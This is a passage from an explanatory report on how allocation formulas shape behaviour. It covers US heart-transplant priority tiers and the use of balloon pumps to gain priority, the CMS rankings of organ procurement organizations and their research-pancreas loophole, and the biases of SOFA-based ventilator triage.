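The OPTN's records seem to support the charge. In the first three years, centres registered 2,206 candidates in tier 2 on the basis of a balloon pump. For 83% of them, no earlier tier 3 application listed any attempt to use inotropes. But in a second set of records on the same candidates, the share without qualifying inotrope treatment was 65%. Centres did not yet have to prove that drugs had failed, so some of these candidates may have received inotropes that their centres didn't record.

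Doctors' loyalty to their own patients explains the same facts without bad faith. Carmack cites a study in which tier 2 candidates had a median wait of six days, and 82% received a heart within 28 days. A doctor who stuck to drugs while other centres used pumps would put their own patient at a disadvantage. After the change, centres that made more use of temporary devices had fewer bad outcomes on the waiting list, which had not been true before. The person who waits longer as a result is usually a stranger at another hospital. If every doctor reasons this way, tier 2 fills up and the advantage shrinks, while more patients have an invasive device they might have done without.

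A third possibility is that the patients got better care. *Cardiac Surgery in Advanced Heart Failure* describes it as surprising that waiting-list outcomes improved for transplant candidates with balloon pumps, given the pump's poor record in randomised trials. The improvement is less surprising if the group had come to include healthier people who also got hearts sooner, because its outcomes would then have improved even if the pump did nothing.

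Doctors' loyalty to their patients probably explains most of the shift. This explanation doesn't require any doctor to have broken a rule, and it fits a response that spread to nearly every centre. Some doctors surely used pumps they thought unnecessary, but allocation records don't show what a doctor believed.

### Fewer deaths, and who paid for them

Despite all this, the new system did better than the old one at its main task. *Waitlist mortality and post transplant survival* compares high-priority candidates before and after the change, excluding those on ECMO. Waiting-list mortality fell from 19% to 7%, and the wait fell from 71 days to 19. Three-year survival after a transplant was about the same, at 86% before the change and 85% after it.

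Part of that improvement comes from a change in which patients counted as high priority. Quader and colleagues report that the share of new candidates in the high-priority tiers rose from 25% to 35%, although patients overall were about as ill as before. Adding less ill patients to a group lowers its death rate even if no patient does better. Wider sharing of hearts began at the same time, so the rest of the improvement can't all be attributed to the tiers.

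The results for ECMO patients are harder to explain away, because ECMO is so invasive that doctors are less likely to use it just to gain priority. Quader and colleagues cite a study in which these patients' time on ECMO while waiting fell from seven days to four, and their waiting-list mortality fell from 19.3% to 6.3%. In *Analysis of the revised heart allocation policy*, the death rate of ECMO patients in the 180 days after a transplant fell from 28.6% to 8.4%. Among all recipients in that analysis, the rate rose from 5.8% to 8.0%, but after adjustment for patients' risks the difference could easily have been due to chance.

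Hearts also had to travel further. The average time a heart spent without a blood supply rose from 3.0 to 3.4 hours, and transport became more expensive.

The 2018 change probably hurt people with LVADs most. Stable patients with these pumps had been in the second-highest tier, and the change moved them to tier 4. According to *Complications and Status Upgrades among Adult Heart Transplant Candidates with Durable LVADs*, surgeons then implanted far fewer of them, especially in people waiting for a transplant. An LVAD lets a patient leave hospital, but it now comes with a long wait for a heart, so doctors have a reason to avoid LVADs as well as a reason to favour other treatments.

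The OPTN has since approved a partial remedy that moves stable LVAD patients to tier 3 after six years on the device and to tier 2 after eight. Ahn, Attia and colleagues (2026), in *Potential Impact of the OPTN Status Escalation Policy*, explain that the aim is to reach these patients before they suffer complications. Many patients and transplant programmes objected that the waits were too long to achieve this.

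### Proof that the drugs had failed

The OPTN's heart committee considered moving patients on balloon pumps down to tier 3, where death rates now suggested they belonged. It decided against this because the pump is the best treatment for some very ill patients, who would have lost priority. Instead, it proposed requiring doctors to show that inotropes had already failed, and the board approved the change on 4 December 2023.

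Under the amendment, the woman in the example would normally need to receive milrinone before a balloon pump could put her in tier 2. If her blood pressure rose to 98 on the drug, she would no longer meet the criteria for shock and would stay in tier 3. If it stayed at 86, with a cardiac index below 2.0 and a wedge pressure above 15, her doctors could insert the pump and move her to tier 2. To keep her there after 14 days, they would have to show that she could not manage without the pump even on inotropes, and that a durable device was unsuitable.

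The committee applied the same test to the Impella and similar pumps so that centres could not avoid it by switching devices. It exempted devices that require major surgery because it thought them too invasive for doctors to use just to raise a patient's priority. Patients in an emergency, such as those who have needed CPR, can still qualify without trying drugs first if there was no time to take the usual measurements.

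Commenters pointed out that inotropes can cause dangerous heart rhythms, and the committee responded by letting patients qualify if this happened to them. But priority still depends on treatment, so a doctor with good reasons to go straight to a pump now has an incentive to try a drug first. The amendment does at least tie priority to how the patient's body responds, which a doctor can't choose as easily as a device.

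The change took effect on 17 September 2025, almost seven years after the tiers did. OPTN (2025) attributes the last part of the delay to federal review of the new data forms that centres would have to fill in. OPTN's monitoring results were not yet available at that point, and studies of device use published in 2026 relied on data from before the change, so there is no good measurement yet of whether the amendment worked.

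### From balloon pumps to Impellas and exceptions

Doctors had begun to replace the balloon pump before the amendment took effect. *The changing landscape of temporary mechanical circulatory support devices* (2026) compares 2,226 adults who received hearts in 2019 with 3,099 who received them in 2024.

| Device at the time of transplant | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Balloon pump | 37.8% | 23.5% |
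| Impella | 4.2% | 35.3% |
| ECMO | 6.0% | 9.2% |
| Durable ventricular assist device | 42.4% | 19.8% |

Both temporary pumps led to the same tier, so priority alone can't explain why doctors switched from one to the other. They may have preferred the Impella for medical reasons. But the combined share for the two pumps rose from 42.0% to 58.8%, as one would expect if tier 2 remained attractive, though a few patients may have had both. Survival 90 days after the transplant was about 95% in both years. By 2024 the Impella was the more common device, and a rule that covered only balloon pumps would have missed it, so the committee was right to include it.

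Exceptions have also become more common, although the 2018 change was partly meant to reduce them. Narang, Cascino and colleagues (2026), in *Variability in Status 1 Exception Practices and Candidate Outcomes*, found that the share of candidates listed in tier 1 rose from 7.1% to 14.4% between 2018 and 2024. The share listed in tier 1 by exception rose from 2.3% to 9.8%, which accounts for all of the increase. Candidates with an exception received hearts about as quickly as others in tier 1 but were roughly 30% less likely to die or become too ill for a transplant. Centres also differed widely in how often they used exceptions.

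Many of these patients were probably still in about the right tier. *Are exceptions justified in the current heart allocation system?* also found that exception patients in tiers 1 and 2 had lower death rates than patients who met the standard criteria, but much higher death rates than patients in the lower tiers, so no other tier would have suited them better. In tiers 3 and 4, exception patients died more often than other patients in those tiers. The evidence therefore supports reviewing exceptions more strictly more than it supports abolishing them.

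Review is currently weak. Regional boards handle between 800 and 3,900 forms a month, most of them about exceptions, and approve a high proportion of the requests. They usually rule after the patient has moved up, so a patient can receive a heart before the board rejects the request. At an August 2025 meeting, committee members complained that misuse of exceptions was growing and lacked consequences (OPTN, 2025). They discussed a single national board, review before a patient moves up, and time limits. The committee also expected the amendment to increase requests at first, as centres adapted to it. It was still planning the reform that December, according to its meeting agenda (OPTN's *Heart Transplantation Committee*, 2025).

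### A score based on the patient's condition

The committee has also considered a more basic change, which would rank patients by their predicted risk of death instead of mainly by their treatment. The proposed measure is the US candidate risk score (US-CRS). OPTN (2025) records general support in September 2025 for first trying the score as an aid to reviewers of exception requests, where doctors could see how well it performed. One suggestion was to calculate it for every patient on the list. Members were wary of going further because the board had just paused work on continuous distribution, a plan to replace the tiers with a single points score. A risk score for everyone might look like the same project.

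Blood tests would be harder to influence than a choice between two pumps, but a risk score that ignored devices might give too low a rank to the patients who most depend on them. A patient on ECMO may have reassuring results only because the machine is doing the heart's work, just as dialysis can make a patient with failed kidneys look healthy on a creatinine test. The model the committee discussed in August would have included devices as well as blood results, but if a device adds points, doctors have a reason to use it.

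## Scoring the organisations that collect organs: the research pancreas count

Formulas govern the supply of organs as well as their distribution. In the United States, 55 non-profits called organ procurement organizations (OPOs) look for potential donors in hospitals, ask families for consent, recover the organs and deliver them to transplant centres. Each has a monopoly in its region. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *How to save thousands of lives & billions of dollars* (2026), every hospital must work with its assigned OPO, even if the government has judged that OPO unsafe, and OPOs have faced no competition since the 1980s.

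A federal rule of December 2020 was meant to change that by ranking OPOs on their results. But the ranking gave the same credit for a pancreas sent to a laboratory as for one that was transplanted. The rule led many OPOs to collect more pancreases for research, much as the heart tiers had led doctors to change their patients' treatment.

### Why the old measures had to go

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the main public health insurance programmes, certifies OPOs. Under its earlier rules, from 2006, CMS judged an OPO's donation rate against the number of "eligible deaths" in its area. A death was eligible if the person was aged 70 or under, had been declared brain-dead by doctors, and had none of a list of conditions, such as certain cancers. OPOs reported these figures themselves and nobody verified them, so an OPO could improve its rate either by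 finding more donors or by counting fewer deaths as eligible.

In its proposal for *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage*, CMS (2019) accepted that these measures were not objective or transparent enough for the public to trust. It added that they gave OPOs too little reason to adopt better practices.

### Two rates and three tiers

The 2020 rule took the denominator out of the OPOs' hands. CMS now estimates each area's donor potential from death certificates, by counting hospital deaths of people aged 75 or under from causes consistent with donation, such as strokes, heart disease and injuries. It then calculates two rates:

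- Donation rate = donors ÷ donor potential
- Transplant rate = organs transplanted ÷ donor potential, adjusted for age

CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Organ Procurement Organizations Conditions for Coverage* (2026), a proposed revision of the rule, explains why it uses both a donation rate and a transplant rate. An OPO that was good at placing organs from young, healthy donors could reach a high transplant rate while ignoring older people who might give only one or two organs. The donation rate gives OPOs a reason to pursue these older donors too.

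CMS compares each rate with two thresholds from the previous year: the median OPO's rate and the lowest rate in the top quarter. To allow for chance, it uses the upper end of the rate's confidence interval, which is roughly the highest underlying rate that fits the OPO's results.

| Tier | Result | Consequence when the four-year cycle ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Reaches the top-quarter threshold on both rates | Keeps its area |
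| 2 | Reaches the median on both, but not the top quarter on both | Must compete with other OPOs for its area |
| 3 | Misses the median on either rate | Loses its certification |

Because OPOs are scored against the previous year's thresholds, none has to fail for another to succeed. In principle all 55 could reach tier 1, and on 2023 data 30 did.

### The clause and the law behind it

Under the 2020 definitions, a pancreas "counts as an organ even if it is used for research". A dead person also counted as a donor if an OPO recovered only their pancreas, for research, so a single research pancreas could raise both rates.

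The provision came from a 2004 law on pancreatic islets, the clusters of cells that make insulin. Surgeons had begun transplanting islets into people with type 1 diabetes, and some recipients no longer needed insulin injections. Congress wanted more pancreases for this work, so it required CMS to count pancreases "used for islet cell transplantation or research" when certifying OPOs.

CMS considered giving research pancreases a separate measure or less than full credit, but concluded in 2020 that the law allowed neither. That reading is hard to defend, because Congress had told CMS to count these pancreases but had not told it to treat research use as a transplant. Under the same law, the 2006 rules had counted pancreases for islet research and for islet transplants in separate measures, and CMS's 2026 proposal accepts that the law does not require every measure to include them.

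CMS also expected the clause to make little difference. OPOs had been recovering 500 to 600 research pancreases a year, equal to 1.73% of transplants in 2018, and CMS projected a similar share in future. Like the heart committee's death rates, the forecast was based on behaviour from before the new incentive existed.

### The surge

*Impact of CMS Final Rule on Organ Procurement Organization Metrics* (Miller, Wood and colleagues, 2024) uses the national transplant registry to compare the 26 months before the rule's publication with the 26 months after.

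| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Research pancreases as a share of all organs counted as transplants | 1.7% | 5.1% |
| Highest share at any OPO | 10.8% | 20.3% |
| Donors who gave only a research pancreas, as a share of all donors | 0.22% | 1.83% |
| Highest share at any OPO | 4.9% | 9.0% |

These averages understate how far practice had changed by the end. In the 12 months to February 2023, research pancreases made up 7.05% of the organs counted, and people who gave only a research pancreas made up 2.84% of donors. The response was uneven. The share of research pancreases rose at 36 of the 58 OPOs, by more than ten percentage points at five of them, and fell at 19.

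In *Procurement of Pancreatic Tissue for Research From Deceased Donors*, Goldberg, Lahrman and Wadsworth (2023) call the clause a carve-out and report that their earlier work had also found an increase. Their team was from the University of Miami and an Ohio OPO, so some of the scrutiny came from inside the industry.

The exact size of the surge is uncertain. CMS's 2026 proposal gives national totals of 562 research pancreases in 2020, 573 in 2021, 1,448 in 2022 and 2,004 in 2024. But a letter from four senators (U.S. Senate, 2024) reports that ten OPOs under investigation recovered 1,606 in 2022, more than CMS's figure for the whole country. The most likely explanation is that OPOs reclassified their records in 2024 and that CMS's later totals leave out many of the pancreases used for research unrelated to islets. If so, the real increase was steeper than CMS reported.

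### How 40 pancreases could save an OPO

Suppose an OPO has a donor potential of 2,000. In one year, surgeons transplant 700 organs that it recovered from 220 donors. It also sends researchers 40 pancreases, 30 from those donors and 10 from people who donated nothing else.

With n for donor potential, p for the donation rate and k for the number of organs, simple approximations to the upper limits (ignoring the age adjustment) are:

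Donation: p + 1.645 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

Transplant: (k + 1.645 × √k)/n

The medians in the last column are the real ones that CMS used to judge performance in 2023.

| | Without research pancreases | With them | Median to reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation rate | 11.0% | 11.5% | |
| Upper limit | 12.2% | 12.7% | 12.49% |
| Transplant rate | 35.0% | 37.0% | |
| Upper limit | 37.2% | 39.2% | 38.56% |
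| Tier | 3 | 2 | |

The 40 research pancreases make up 5.4% of the organs counted, close to the national average after the rule. Counting them gives the organisation a chance to compete for certification it would otherwise certainly lose, although no additional patient has received an organ.

The allowance for chance also affects an OPO's tier. An OPO with the same underlying rates but a donor potential of only 500 would have upper limits of 13.3% and 39.4%, and would reach tier 2 without any research pancreases. Smaller OPOs get a larger allowance, which is statistically correct but gives a large OPO near the threshold more reason to look for extra organs to count.

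The example holds the medians fixed, but they rise when other OPOs recover more research pancreases, so an OPO that ignores the incentive can fall behind without doing any worse. Miller and colleagues recalculated both the thresholds and the rates for 2021, and found that leaving out research pancreases would have changed the tier of six of the 57 OPOs then operating. Four would have dropped a tier, including one that would have fallen into tier 3. The other two would have moved up from tier 3 to tier 2. Research pancreases made up 1% or less of the organs counted at both, so they faced decertification partly because other OPOs had collected more research pancreases.

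### Were the OPOs cheating?

In fairness to the OPOs, they did what the rule rewarded. It required "bona fide research conducted by a qualified researcher", and its definitions did not limit that research to islets. Congress had also wanted more pancreases to reach scientists, and among the ten OPOs that the senators investigated, the number used for islet research rose from 148 in 2018 to 769 in 2022.

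The best evidence against them is in the same records. Total recovery at those OPOs rose far faster, from 169 to 1,606, so the share that went to islet research fell from 88% to 48%. The senators also quote a message an OPO executive sent to colleagues within days of the rule: "Savvy (or cynical?) OPOs ought to start a pancreas for research program immediately."

A weaker argument from CMS is that clinical trials of islet cells did not increase along with the pancreases. It found only 16 active trials in October 2023, with room for 325 people, and four in November 2025. But most of the research that the clause covers is laboratory work that involves no transplants, so a count of clinical trials can't be used to estimate how many pancreases scientists needed.

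This case differs from the one in Göttingen, where dialysis sessions were invented. If the pancreases reached real researchers, OPOs followed the wording of the rule, and the fault lay mainly in what CMS chose to count. The senators' concern about families is more serious, because relatives may have agreed to donation after OPOs misled them about what would happen to the organs.

### Four years of letters and clarifications

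The Senate Finance Committee raised the problem in April 2022, before the new measures took effect that August. It told the health department that the number of research pancreases had already doubled in 2021 and asked CMS to close the loophole. Health secretary Xavier Becerra replied that CMS would watch for "potential gaming of the metrics". In March 2023 the committee demanded records from ten OPOs, and that July it took its early findings to senior CMS officials.

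CMS clarified on 18 January 2024 that only islet research counted. The senators replied in June that a memo was not enough. They wanted a formal amendment limiting credit to approved clinical trials, and some way to check the OPOs' reports. The transplant network's data could confirm what had happened to the other organs in the ranking, but CMS still relied on OPOs' own reports about research pancreases, even though the rule was meant to abolish self-reporting.

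The existing codes did not distinguish islet research from other research. CMS's August 2024 memo, *Organ Procurement Organization (OPO) Conditions for Coverage*, introduced new codes and required OPOs to correct their data back to 2021 and to keep proof that a qualified researcher had accepted each pancreas for islet research.

CMS went further in January 2026 and proposed removing research pancreases from the transplant rate. It agreed that including them did not serve patients on the waiting list and acknowledged that OPOs may have used them to "mask their performance". Under the proposal, the imaginary OPO would still reach the median donation rate with its ten pancreas-only donors, but its transplant rate would fall back to 35.0%, which would put it in tier 3.

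The proposal leaves research pancreases in the donation rate, so an OPO that does well on transplants but narrowly misses the median for donors would still gain from them. A pancreas would count once a research programme accepts it and freezes the islets, even if no experiment follows. CMS again expects little effect on the rankings because there is little islet research. This forecast has a better basis than the one in 2020 because CMS now plans to verify the paperwork, but the earlier forecast also assumed that demand from researchers would limit supply.

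### Did the ranking produce more transplants?

Despite the pancreas clause, the rule may have done a lot of good. CMS reports that the median transplant rate rose by 7.3% between 2021 and 2023, compared with 1% between 2017 and 2019. The median donation rate rose by 11% in the later period and 2.6% in the earlier one.

Research pancreases inflate these figures somewhat. By CMS's count, OPOs recovered about 1,250 more of them in 2023 than in 2021, equal to almost 3% of the 45,407 transplants it reports for 2023. That could account for a noticeable part of the rise in the transplant rate, but not for the growth in operations on patients, from 42,889 in 2022 to 48,150 in 2024. CMS credits the pressure of the tiers, but a comparison over time cannot separate their effect from other changes in medicine, and every OPO came under the rule at once, so there are no OPOs outside it for comparison.

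The tiers will first determine certification at the end of the 2022–2026 cycle. CMS estimates that about ten OPOs will lose certification and 16 will have to compete for their areas, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy. AOPO (2026), the OPOs' trade association, warns of "potentially catastrophic disruptions" to the supply of organs. In March, CMS (2026) expected to issue a final version of its revisions late in the year. Law360's *Organ Procurement Rule Could Spur 'Perverse Incentives'* reports that by October a Florida judge had allowed the ranking rule to go ahead.

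CMS has already acted against two OPOs without using the tiers. CMS (2025) announced that it would decertify the Miami organisation in March 2026. *HHS moves to decertify organ procurement group over patient safety failures* (Mukherjee, 2026) reports a similar move against Network for Hope, which covers Kentucky and parts of three neighbouring states. CMS separately inspects how OPOs treat potential donors before death, which counts of donors and organs do not measure. Its 2026 proposal lists pursuing patients with too much remaining brain function as an example of unsound practice.

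### Transplant centres and risky operations

An OPO gets no credit for an organ that every transplant centre refuses, and for years federal rules gave centres a reason to refuse. CMS judged centres partly on how many of their patients and transplanted organs survived the first year. Suppose a patient has a 70% chance of surviving the year with a transplant and a 40% chance without one. The transplant would greatly help the patient but lower the results of a centre where 95% of recipients survive. Adjusting for risk reduces this problem only to the extent that the risk is recorded, and a surgeon may see frailty that isn't on any form. CMS's *Request for Information* (2021) explains that the agency had dropped the outcome requirements for renewing a centre's approval because they discouraged centres from using imperfect organs that could still do more for patients than dialysis. The decision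 shows that regulators took the problem seriously, but it doesn't show how many patients or organs centres had turned down because of it. Refusals continued after the change, and in 2026 CMS was still concerned that OPOs were passing over older or sicker donors because they expected centres to reject the organs.

### Skipping down the list

Refusals take time, and a recovered organ deteriorates while the OPO works through the ranked list. If a kidney from an older donor will be usable for ten more hours and each refusal takes half an hour, the OPO can try 20 centres. If the first centre likely to accept is 40th on the list, the kidney will be wasted unless the OPO skips ahead to that centre.

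Such cases make it hard to judge the growth in allocation out of sequence, which had reached about 18% by 2024. The 2020 rule gives an OPO the same credit for a kidney whether it goes to the first patient or the 40th, and none if it is not transplanted. This rewards an OPO for a justified rescue, but also for calling a friendly surgeon first to save itself trouble, even if the second patient on the list would have accepted the kidney.

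The timing fits the explanation that pressure from the tiers drove the increase, but it also fits the other one, since OPOs were recovering more organs that are hard to place. In 2024 there were 7,280 donors whose hearts had stopped, 23.5% more than the year before, and their organs often need more careful matching. The two explanations overlap, because the rule was meant to make OPOs pursue such donors. The favouritism that *The New York Times* uncovered makes it hard to believe that OPOs skipped patients only to save organs. Better evidence would come from comparing how many centres had refused each organ before the OPO left the list, and how often similar organs were wasted when the OPO followed it.

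The federal response has so far focused more on oversight than on the incentive. The CMS proposal of January 2026 would define failures in allocation as an unsound medical practice, which can be grounds for ending an OPO's agreement immediately. But it would also require OPOs to seek out more of the organs that are hardest to place in sequence, and CMS asked whether this might put unreasonable pressure on them. CMS proposed no change to the credit an OPO receives for placing an organ out of sequence.

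## Ventilator triage by organ-failure score

Unlike the formulas that transplant networks use every day, US states' ventilator rules were written for emergencies that might never come. Researchers found most of the faults in these rules by applying them to the records of patients whose care had not been rationed. The rules are part of a state's crisis standards of care, its plan for rationing treatment when an emergency leaves too little for everyone. More than 30 states developed such guidelines during the COVID-19 pandemic, according to Jezmir, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2021) in *Performance of Crisis Standards of Care Guidelines*. Nearly 90% of the states with a scoring method based it on the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment (SOFA), which grades how badly a patient's organs are failing.

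### From a score to a ventilator

SOFA scores each of six organ systems from 0 to 4, so totals run from 0 to 24, and a higher total is worse. Doctors score the lungs by the oxygen in the blood, the circulation by blood pressure and the drugs needed to support it, the liver by bilirubin, the kidneys by creatinine, and clotting by platelet count. They score the brain by the Glasgow Coma Scale, which grades how well a patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. Most protocols aim to save as many lives as possible, and they use a low SOFA score as a proxy for a good chance of survival.

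Most protocols then group the scores into priority bands. *Accuracy of the Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score for In-Hospital Mortality* (Miller, Han and colleagues, 2021) compared three systems that many other states and hospitals imitated.

| Where developed | Top band | Middle bands | Bottom band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania | 0–5 | 6–8 and 9–11 | 12 or more |
| New York | 0–7 | 8–11 | 12 or more |
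| Maryland | 0–8 | 9–11 and 12–14 | 15 or more |

About 70% of states also counted other illnesses. Maryland's 2021 protocol added three points if a patient was likely to die within a year anyway, according to *Investigating ethical tradeoffs in crisis standards of care* (2024). New York set its bands by SOFA alone and broke ties by lottery. Colorado broke ties first in favour of children, health workers and first responders, then in favour of younger patients, pregnant patients and people caring for the elderly. It used a lottery only if those criteria left a tie.

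The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, sets out the rest of the process. A triage officer makes the decision so that the doctor treating the patient doesn't have to. The officer may apply only the principles in the document, a rule that would have excluded much of what the Seattle committee discussed. Twice a day, hospital leaders and triage officers decide which scores qualify for intensive care. Each patient who qualifies gets a trial of treatment, and the team reassesses them at intervals. If a patient has become much worse and others are waiting, the team withdraws the ventilator. Families can challenge an initial refusal only by claiming an error in the scoring or the tie-break, but they can appeal a withdrawal to an independent committee.

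### What SOFA was for

European intensive care specialists devised SOFA at a meeting in Versailles in 1994 and published it in 1996 (*Update of the sequential organ failure assessment score*, 2026). They wanted a common way to describe how organ failure develops and how new treatments affect it. In *Predictive Value of Sequential Organ Failure Assessment Score* (2022), Gershengorn, Patel and colleagues quote the original paper's statement that the purpose was "not to predict outcome."

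Later studies found that patients with higher SOFA scores died more often, and in 2006 a Canadian team built a triage protocol for pandemic influenza around the score. The score was convenient because it is simple and uses measurements that intensive care units already take.

It also works quite well for comparing large groups. In Miller's data, which came from ordinary intensive care in 2014 and 2015, 5% of white patients in New York's top band died in hospital, compared with 21% in the middle band and 50% in the bottom one. But a triage officer has to choose among people who all need life support. In a pandemic that mainly affects the lungs, many of them have one badly failing organ and similar total scores. *Age and Saving Lives in Crisis Standards of Care* (Hermsen, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) found that about three-quarters of the scores of patients on life support during the pandemic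 fell in New York's top band.

### A patient with old kidney damage

Suppose a man with severe pneumonia gets three points for his lungs and one for low blood pressure. He also has chronic kidney disease, and his stable creatinine of 2.4 milligrams per decilitre adds two points, so his SOFA score is 6 instead of 4.

Under the Pennsylvania bands, those two points move him from the top band to the second. In a severe shortage, he would go without a ventilator while an otherwise identical man with healthy kidneys got one. Under the New York or Maryland bands, he would stay in the top band.

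A single creatinine reading doesn't show whether kidney damage is new. Two men with a creatinine of 2.4 both get two points, even if one has long had that level and the other's was 1.0 yesterday. The second man's kidneys are failing now, and his outlook is probably worse. Creatinine also misleads in transplant scores, but there the problem is that it depends partly on muscle.

Colorado's rule could count the same disease twice, once in SOFA and again in its index of chronic illnesses. Jezmir and colleagues removed kidney disease from the index and found that the rule ranked patients in their data just as well without this second penalty.

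### How well the score picked survivors

Gershengorn and colleagues reported some of the best results for SOFA, using 20,045 admissions to the University of Miami's hospitals. SOFA predicted death in hospital with an AUC of 0.835 for patients with COVID-19 and 0.810 for those without. These figures overstate the score's value for triage, because many hospital patients are in little danger and are easy to rank below the very ill. Among patients on ventilators, the AUC was 0.713 with COVID-19 and 0.792 without. The difference between these two groups could be due to chance, since only 629 patients were on ventilators.

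Raschke and colleagues tested SOFA on 675 COVID-19 patients at the point they needed a ventilator. SOFA's AUC was only 0.59, compared with 0.66 for age alone, according to Healio's *SOFA score inadequate for triaging critically ill patients with COVID-19* (2021). The researchers concluded that the score was not accurate enough for ventilator triage.

Jezmir and colleagues compared New York's SOFA bands, ungrouped SOFA scores and a modified version of Colorado's rule on 2,272 adults with COVID-19 at 68 hospitals. The AUCs for death within 28 days were 0.61, 0.64 and 0.67, respectively. They then simulated choosing one patient from a random group of five, excluding groups in which everyone had lived or everyone had died.

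| Rule | Choices left to a lottery | Choices that went to a survivor |
|---|---|---|
| New York | 94% | 61% |
| Colorado | 42% | 70% |

New York's rule picked a survivor in 61% of choices, which must be close to the result of chance because the rule left nearly every choice to a lottery. Colorado's more elaborate rule therefore picked about nine more survivors per hundred choices than a lottery would have. Using age to break ties raised New York's figure to 71%, about the same as Colorado's.

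SOFA performed even worse in a study by Hermsen and colleagues. They built a model on data from 12 Midwestern hospitals and tested it at ten others. In their sample, 90% of admissions had COVID-19. At the test hospitals, SOFA had an AUC of 0.54, and New York's bands had 0.51, barely better than chance. Adding age raised the AUC to 0.62. (The 0.66 in the paper's abstract matches the result from the hospitals used to build the model.) SOFA alone predicted that 13% of patients under 40 would die, but 5% did. For patients over 80, it predicted 14%, but 31% died.

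Poor records may explain some of this failure, since the test hospitals gave the maximum brain score much more often than the other hospitals did. But a triage team would have had to use the same kind of records.

### Lower death rates among Black patients with the same score

Deepshikha Ashana, a critical care physician, and her colleagues (2021) examined 113,158 Black and white patients with sepsis or acute respiratory failure at 27 hospitals. She reports in Penn LDI's *Racial Bias in Mortality Prediction Scores* that SOFA overestimated deaths among Black patients and underestimated them among white patients. In what she calls a rudimentary simulation, SOFA bands wrongly kept 9.4% of all Black patients out of the highest-priority band, and these patients made up 81% of the Black patients in the lower bands. Leaving creatinine out of the score reduced the miscalibration.

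SOFA ranked patients slightly more accurately among Black patients (AUC 0.72) than among white patients (AUC 0.67). A hospital that checked only these AUCs would have seen no sign that the score disadvantaged Black patients.

Miller and colleagues found a similar bias among 95,549 intensive care patients at 118 hospitals. In the top band of the Pennsylvania system, 2.7% of Black patients died, compared with 3.8% of white patients. When the researchers examined the six organs separately, Black patients with a given kidney score were less likely to die than white patients with the same score. The difference was reversed for platelets and was not significant for the other four organs.

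To estimate how many patients the bias would affect, Miller and colleagues raised the cutoffs for Black patients by two points, the amount needed to equalize death rates among the Black and white patients who qualified for treatment. They concluded that the rules would wrongly exclude 2.3% to 15.6% of Black patients, depending on the protocol and the severity of the shortage.

The upper figure probably overstates the problem. It refers to 2,601 Black patients with scores of 6 or 7. About 9% of them died, according to the paper's death counts, compared with 11% of white patients with the same scores, so SOFA did exaggerate the Black patients' risk. But the Black patients' death rate was still more than twice the average for white patients in the top band. Moving all of these Black patients into the top band would make the two groups' averages equal, but would not show that each of them had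 been as likely to survive as the white patients just above the cutoff.

Other studies compared scores instead of survival. *Racial disparities in the SOFA score among patients hospitalized with COVID-19* found that Black patients in the Yale New Haven system were more likely than white patients to have a score of 6 or above. Mills, in *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines*, cites a result from Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya in which triage by SOFA alone gave ventilators to 44% of Black patients and 54% of white patients. These gaps matter in themselves, but they could arise because Black patients were sicker when they reached hospital. Equal scores don't rule out bias either. In Miller's data, Black and white patients had the same median score, and the bias appeared only when the researchers looked at who had died.

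The evidence on COVID-19 patients is more mixed. Gershengorn and colleagues found that SOFA was well calibrated for COVID-19 patients of every racial and ethnic group, though some groups were small. Among ventilated patients with and without COVID-19, however, its AUC was 0.719 for non-Hispanic Black patients and 0.871 for non-Hispanic white patients. Jezmir and colleagues found that Colorado's rule was also less accurate at ranking Black patients than white patients (0.62 against 0.68), while New York's showed no significant difference.

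### Disability complaints and the removal of age

In 2020, before most of these tests existed, disability organisations objected to triage plans because some excluded people by diagnosis. Alabama's 2010 criteria described people with severe intellectual disability as unlikely candidates for a ventilator. The federal health department's Office for Civil Rights settled complaints against several states by negotiation. Alabama withdrew its criteria from public view. Pennsylvania revised its plan in April 2020 and Tennessee in June, and Arizona changed its rules in 2021 with advice from the office.

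Tennessee's revised plan also allowed adjustments to SOFA itself. SOFA includes the Glasgow Coma Scale, which gives a worse score to anyone who can't speak or move normally, including a person with cerebral palsy who never could. A lifelong disability, like old kidney damage, can therefore look like new organ failure.

The University of Pittsburgh's policy contains similar safeguards. It excludes nobody because of a diagnosis, and it omits any list of fatal conditions because staff might apply the list without examining the patient. People who arrive with their own long-term ventilators keep them, and patients with certain disabilities may need a longer trial of treatment. The policy also disregards life expectancy beyond one year, so a patient likely to live three more years ranks equally with one likely to live 30. This protects people whose disability or poverty has shortened their lives,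 but it may save fewer years of life. The UK liver score also disregards later years, but only because its designers lacked data on them.

The role of age was harder to settle. Federal guidance in 2020 warned against denying care because of judgements about a person's "relative 'worth'" based on disability or age, and many states then removed age from their plans or gave it less weight. Hermsen and colleagues argue that the states went further than the law required. The guidance was not binding, no court tested it, and regulations under the Age Discrimination Act allow age to stand in for a characteristic that can't practically be measured. Govind Persad, a legal scholar on the team, had co-written the 2009 paper on allocation principles that favoured younger people.

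Their legal argument seems sound, and ignoring age clearly made SOFA less accurate. But people might object to their formula, which adds 0.26 points to the SOFA score for each year of age over 18. A 30-year-old with a SOFA score of 15 would rank about level with an 80-year-old with a score of 2. Since most patients on life support have scores of 7 or below, the formula would often come close to ranking them by age.

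### Did anyone lose a ventilator?

Hospitals seldom used these protocols. None of the hospitals that Hermsen and colleagues or Jezmir studied activated crisis standards, and those in Hermsen's study did not run out of ventilators. Miami never put its policy into effect. In spring 2021, Ashana wrote that no hospital had yet needed to use its standards. Crisis standards were later in force in Alaska and Idaho, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *Racial disparities in study reveal the dangers of using formulas*. *Reflections on New Evidence on Crisis Standards of Care* reports that hospitals used such standards to allocate resources "in some rare cases".

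It is hard to find a documented case in which a US hospital withheld or removed a ventilator because of a SOFA score. A declaration of crisis standards doesn't show that anyone was refused a ventilator, because it can also cover overstretched staff or postponed operations. The term was also used loosely. *CSC Actions by States Summary*, from ASPR TRACIE, the federal health department's emergency information service, cautions that it may have counted a hospital's public statement about "crisis conditions" as a declaration.

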